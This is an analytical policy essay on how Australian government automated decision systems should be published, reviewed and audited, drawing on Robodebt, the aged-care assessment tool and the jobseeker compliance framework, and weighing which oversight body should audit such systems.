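The most serious objection to publishing the rules is that it could help people commit fraud. With a complete specification, a dishonest applicant could design a claim to produce the result they wanted. This concern applies much more to some rules than to others. A rule that selects people for investigation is less useful when they know the threshold, because they can stay just below it. A rule that calculates what someone owes should follow from an Act that is already public. Robodebt used both kinds. DHS had some reason to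 keep secret the size of the mismatch that prompted a letter, but no such reason to conceal the averaging, since recipients could not change what their employers had reported. Freedom of information law already allows for this distinction. It conditionally exempts documents whose release would undermine an agency's tests or audits, but the agency must still weigh the public interest in releasing them.

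Attackers might also use published details to find weaknesses in a system, but the risk depends on how much the agency releases. Source code and network details might help someone break into a server. A plain-English statement that a program divides annual pay by the number of fortnights would not, so agencies can publish the rules without releasing the code.

The same division answers much of the objection about trade secrets. A contractor may own the software, but the business rules set out law and public policy, so a company has a weak claim to keep them secret. The consultation paper considered exempting agencies from transparency duties and other safeguards where disclosure would reveal trade secrets or commercially valuable information. Unless such an exemption covers only the contractor's own material, an agency could avoid scrutiny of its rules by outsourcing the system.

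The department also doubts, correctly, that most people could understand published code, but recommendation 17.1 asks for scrutiny by experts, who can understand it. For everyone else, the department suggested publishing the rules or principles behind an algorithm, or case studies of how the system works. These are good substitutes as long as the program follows the published rules. Robodebt's program did not always do so, as the double counting of wages shows, so an outsider needs to see the code or test the program with sample cases.

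Machine learning systems are harder to explain because they may have no business rules to publish, and even their programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Agencies could instead disclose which data the system uses, what they trained it to predict and how often it errs for different groups. The OAIC's study quotes the legal scholars Andrew Ray, Bridie Adams and Dilan Thampapillai, who argue that an agency may need to release the underlying data to show what the system does and does not consider. Such disclosures allow experts to judge the system as a whole, but they do not give an individual the reasons for a decision. Where a statute entitles people to reasons, an agency that cannot explain its system's results has a legal problem, and keeping the system secret will not solve it. For now, this difficulty affects only a minority of federal systems.

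An agency with good grounds to withhold material from the public can still show it to independent experts in confidence, or to an oversight body with power to inspect it. DSS's lawyers had seen the problem with averaging before Robodebt began, but their advice stayed inside government. An outside expert who had to keep their conclusions secret would be in much the same position. A confidentiality agreement should therefore protect the code and the detection thresholds but leave the expert free to publish a finding that a rule is unlawful.

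## Review of decisions and audit of systems

Merits review can cancel an unlawful debt, but it does not change the program that raised the debt. Someone with authority over the program has to learn of the ruling and act on it. An audit can find a fault in the program even if no one appeals.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which heard welfare cases in two tiers, issued rulings against averaged debts from 2017 onwards. A first-tier ruling settled only the case at hand, and the tribunal did not publish it, so other recipients could not cite it against their own debts. DHS could have appealed to the second tier, which published its decisions, but it let the rulings stand. It therefore lost only one debt at a time and kept the question of averaging out of public view.

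The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officers, and that DSS bring significant rulings to its secretary. It also recommended that agency lawyers who advise on these rulings be trained in their duty to pay due regard to them. It wanted the tribunal that replaced the AAT, now called the Administrative Review Tribunal, to publish first-instance social security decisions that contain significant conclusions of law.

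Publishing tribunal rulings is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works even if officials would rather not know about them. A published ruling in 2017 would have given welfare lawyers an argument they could reuse. But tribunals review only the decisions that people appeal, and recipients who never answered DHS's letters were unlikely to appeal.

### What review needs in order to work

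To use a right of review, people have to know about the decision, understand the reasons for it and apply in time. If the time limit runs from the date of a letter sent to an old address, the right may expire before the person hears of the decision. People also need enough money to live on while they wait for the outcome. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia not recover a debt while the recipient disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. It also asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid commissions and community legal centres when deciding their funding.

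The reviewer must have the power to change the result. In internal review, another officer, usually more senior, in the same agency reconsiders the case. This is generally quicker than going to a tribunal, but the officer follows the agency's policy, so an internal reviewer of a Robodebt debt could correct the pay figures but leave the income averaging in place. A tribunal can reject the policy itself as unlawful.

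In its 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department put forward three options. People could have a right to both internal and external review of every automated decision, a right to external review alone of every automated decision, or a right to external review only where they would have it if a human had decided. Matching the rights that apply to human decisions would cost least, but it would keep every gap in the present law. A universal right would fill those gaps, but it would also duplicate existing rights and open the tribunal to disputes over trivial decisions. The department expected to modify any of the options for each Act, so some differences between Acts would remain even under a consistent framework.

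The department also accepted that an unlawful system can do considerable harm before review stops it. It therefore considered ways to involve people earlier, such as having the system refer a case to an officer when the person's information did not fit the programmed rules. This would help with cases the designers had foreseen as unusual. It would have done little about Robodebt, because someone who had worked for half the year fitted the program's rules.

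For particularly sensitive decisions, the computer could make only favourable decisions and pass any potentially adverse one to an officer. The department objects that, where the law leaves no discretion, referral adds cost and delay without changing the outcome. If a payment is open only to adults, for example, a 17-year-old will get the same refusal from an officer as from a computer. The cost also grows with volume. Properly checking each Robodebt debt would have used up much of the expected savings, which would have been a good reason not to run the scheme at that scale.

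Favourable decisions can also cause harm. If a computer wrongly approves a welfare payment, the agency may later demand the money back. Some existing laws waive such a debt if the person received the money in good faith and repaying it would cause severe hardship. The department suggested that the framework could include similar protection.

An override power would let an official correct a computer's decision without an appeal. The Attorney-General's Department described three possible versions:

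- The official may replace an incorrect decision with the only correct one. This suits decisions with a single lawful answer.
- The official may replace an undesirable decision with a preferable one. This suits decisions that call for judgement.
- The official may change the decision only in the person's favour. This protects people from an unexpected loss, but some will keep money that a computer awarded by mistake.

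All three make decisions less final, and the law would have to state the date from which a replacement decision takes effect. Most existing laws on automation do not require an official who finds an error to replace the decision, because a new one may be pointless, for example if the event it concerned is over. The department suggested requiring the official at least to consider doing so.

### The aged-care assessment tool

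Since November 2025, aged-care assessors have had no legal power to override the results of the algorithms in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the digital application where they record an older person's needs. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that one algorithm sets the person's funding classification. For Support at Home, the government's home-care programme, another sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office, describes the classification algorithm as rules-based, so it is the same broad kind of technology as Robodebt.

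The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the case of the petitioner's partner, who had a brain tumour. The old system had placed the partner at level 3 of four. The new one assigned level 3 of eight, which brought a fraction of the support, and the couple could not afford to make up the difference. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable. These cases are troubling, but they cannot show how often the tool is wrong.

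Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing at first blamed assessors for incorrect results. Assessors can enter wrong answers, but the department assumed that right answers always lead to the right level of care, which families and clinicians dispute. In June 2026 the government changed how officials can correct errors in assessments, which HelloCare considered insufficient. A power to correct errors does not help someone whose assessor answered every question accurately but still thinks the result is inappropriate.

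A tribunal might not be able to help that person either, because it generally has only the powers of the original decision-maker. If the law makes the algorithm's output decisive, a tribunal could probably correct a wrong input and require a fresh result, but it is much less clear that it could set a funding level by its own judgement. A person can therefore have a right of review even though nobody in the process has the power to depart from the algorithm.

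In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the automated aged care assessment tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Critics quoted that month in HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) objected that the investigation did not cover the tool itself.

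EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman's report of 26 October found the department had administered the IAT unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers became results. He called the IAT a "technological black box". The department had released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment. His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or count how many people had received wrong results.

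In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the classification algorithm. But the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so they provide little evidence of how the present version performs when nobody can overrule it.

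The department also argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out more fairly. This argument has some merit, because when funds are short, a generous assessment for one person can lengthen the wait for another. The petition cites a finding by the television programme *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care already approved for them. Those deaths came before the November 2025 rollout, so the shortage predates the loss of the override.

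The department could allow some overrides and still keep decisions consistent. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council recommended that officials consult a senior officer before overriding an expert system. Aged-care assessors could do the same and record their reasons. The department could then count the overrides. If assessors kept raising the classification of people with brain tumours, for example, the department would have good evidence of a fault in the algorithm and could fix it, even for people who had never complained.

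The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. According to the petition, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human control, but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The government instead expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances, which may exclude people with ordinary cases and wrong results. An independent review of the classification and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

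### What an auditor would have to do

The body proposed in recommendation 17.2 would look for faults like these across government. Each part of its work would need different evidence and skills.

To check the technical aspects, auditors would compare the business rules with the Act and the code with the rules, then run invented cases through the program. A single case of someone who worked for half a year and then claimed benefits would have exposed the error in Robodebt's income averaging. Auditors need lawyers and programmers in the same team, a working copy of the system, and access to the agency's legal advice. They also need access to the code of any contractor who wrote the software.

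Auditing a system for fairness and bias requires statistics on how its results differ between groups. A formula applied to everyone can still harm one group most, as Robodebt's did to people with irregular work, and machine learning can reproduce bias from past decisions. Auditors can compare groups only if agencies keep the necessary records, but collecting data on disability or ethnicity raises privacy concerns.

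Usability is easier to test. The auditors would watch people try to use the service and measure how many fail to finish or never respond. Most people in DHS's own pilots did not respond, and DHS could have learned a great deal from that.

Review and audit also have to continue after a system is launched. The Attorney-General's Department raised the option of regular internal and external audits, partly to catch systems that had fallen behind changes in the law. An auditor that waited for complaints would miss many of these systems, so it would need the power to start inquiries on its own initiative. It would also need the power to publish its findings. The Royal Commission did not ask for a power to stop a system, so an auditor that found an unlawful rule would have to rely on ministers, Parliament or a court to act.

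### Which body could do it

Three existing offices could plausibly take on this work, or the government could create a new one.

| Body | What it would bring | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Complaints from the public, investigations on its own initiative, an established guide to ADM | More technical staff, stronger access to information, some means of getting a response to its findings |
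| Information Commissioner | Experience with privacy, disclosure and agencies' publication of ADM | A wider mandate to judge whether decisions are lawful and fair |
| Auditor-General | Experience of auditing whole programs, strong powers of access, reports to Parliament | Continuous monitoring of systems between audits, a channel for complaints |
| New body | Staff and powers chosen for the task | Time, money and clear boundaries with the other three |

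The Ombudsman is the most natural choice among the existing offices. Complaints show where systems are failing, and the office already advises agencies on testing automated systems and making their rules understandable. The Auditor-General would be the strongest alternative, but its office audits only selected subjects and has listed the aged-care assessment system only as a potential one.

The Ombudsman's record on Robodebt is the main argument against that choice. The office investigated the scheme in early 2017 and reported that April. It criticised DHS's communication with recipients and recommended improvements, but did not find income averaging unlawful. Serena Wilson of DSS misled the office that same year.

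The Royal Commission proposed strengthening the Ombudsman's office. Department heads and their staff would have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. The Ombudsman would gain a further power to obtain information, modelled on one in the Auditor-General's Act. Each department's lawyers would oversee its responses to inquiries the Ombudsman had started, and the Ombudsman would keep a log of communications with the department. The Commission also wanted the Ombudsman's powers concerning referrals to the AAT to apply to the tribunal that replaced it. A referral in 2017 might have produced a ruling on income averaging two years before the Solicitor-General gave his opinion.

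A new body would have faced the same officials in 2017, and they could have misled it just as easily. But an auditor with its own programmers could have run a test case and seen the averaging without relying on DHS's description, though it would still have needed independent lawyers to recognise that the calculation was unlawful. The 2017 inquiry is therefore a stronger reason to give the Ombudsman better powers and staff before expanding its role than to choose another office.

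### Jobseeker penalties

The Ombudsman did better with a later welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It tracks whether jobseekers meet conditions such as attending appointments and looking for work, and penalises those who don't. The most severe penalty is to cancel their income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) shares responsibility for the system with Services Australia.

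On 4 February 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework. His office usually investigates in private, but he said disclosure was in the public interest this time (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman launches investigation on Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). His first report, subtitled "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", found that cancellations of income support payments under one section of the social security law were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework*. A 2022 change in the law had required officials to use discretion before cancelling a payment, but the computer system continued to cancel payments automatically.

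Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. Robodebt affected far more people, but each person here lost their income support, and Anderson thought the likely effect on vulnerable jobseekers "catastrophic". Green Left is openly partisan, but its figures come from the Ombudsman's report.

This time the Ombudsman considered whether the program was lawful and reached a conclusion within about six months. But the unlawful cancellations had ended about seven months before he announced his inquiry. A body that monitored systems continuously could have checked in April 2022 whether the program matched the new law. This would have taken little work, since the date of the amendment was known in advance and the auditors would have needed to examine only one rule.

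A second report followed on 9 December 2025. DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). The government also set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers to consider jobseekers' individual circumstances, but The Point (2026) reports that welfare advocates criticised the government's response.

Brookes (2026) reported on 20 October in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after the first suspensions. DEWR said it was introducing "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the earlier unlawful decisions. Both statements could be true. An auditor with the role described in recommendation 17.2 could have tested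 the repaired system before the restart and published the results, so that jobseekers did not have to rely on the department's assurances.

The government has not given any body the role of auditing automated systems. It decided in 2024 that work on the ADM framework would inform its answer to recommendation 17.2, so delays to the framework have also delayed the decision about an auditor. Kate Chaney, whose bill would give the role to the Ombudsman, told Parliament in September 2026 that the government had implemented neither recommendation, according to The Medical Republic. The next month, the Ombudsman's aged-care report faulted the health department for not complying with either. The criticism was a little harsh on 17.2, because that recommendation is addressed to the Commonwealth as a whole and a single department could hardly create an auditor for all the others. For now, the Ombudsman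 investigates individual systems under his general powers, usually after complaints.
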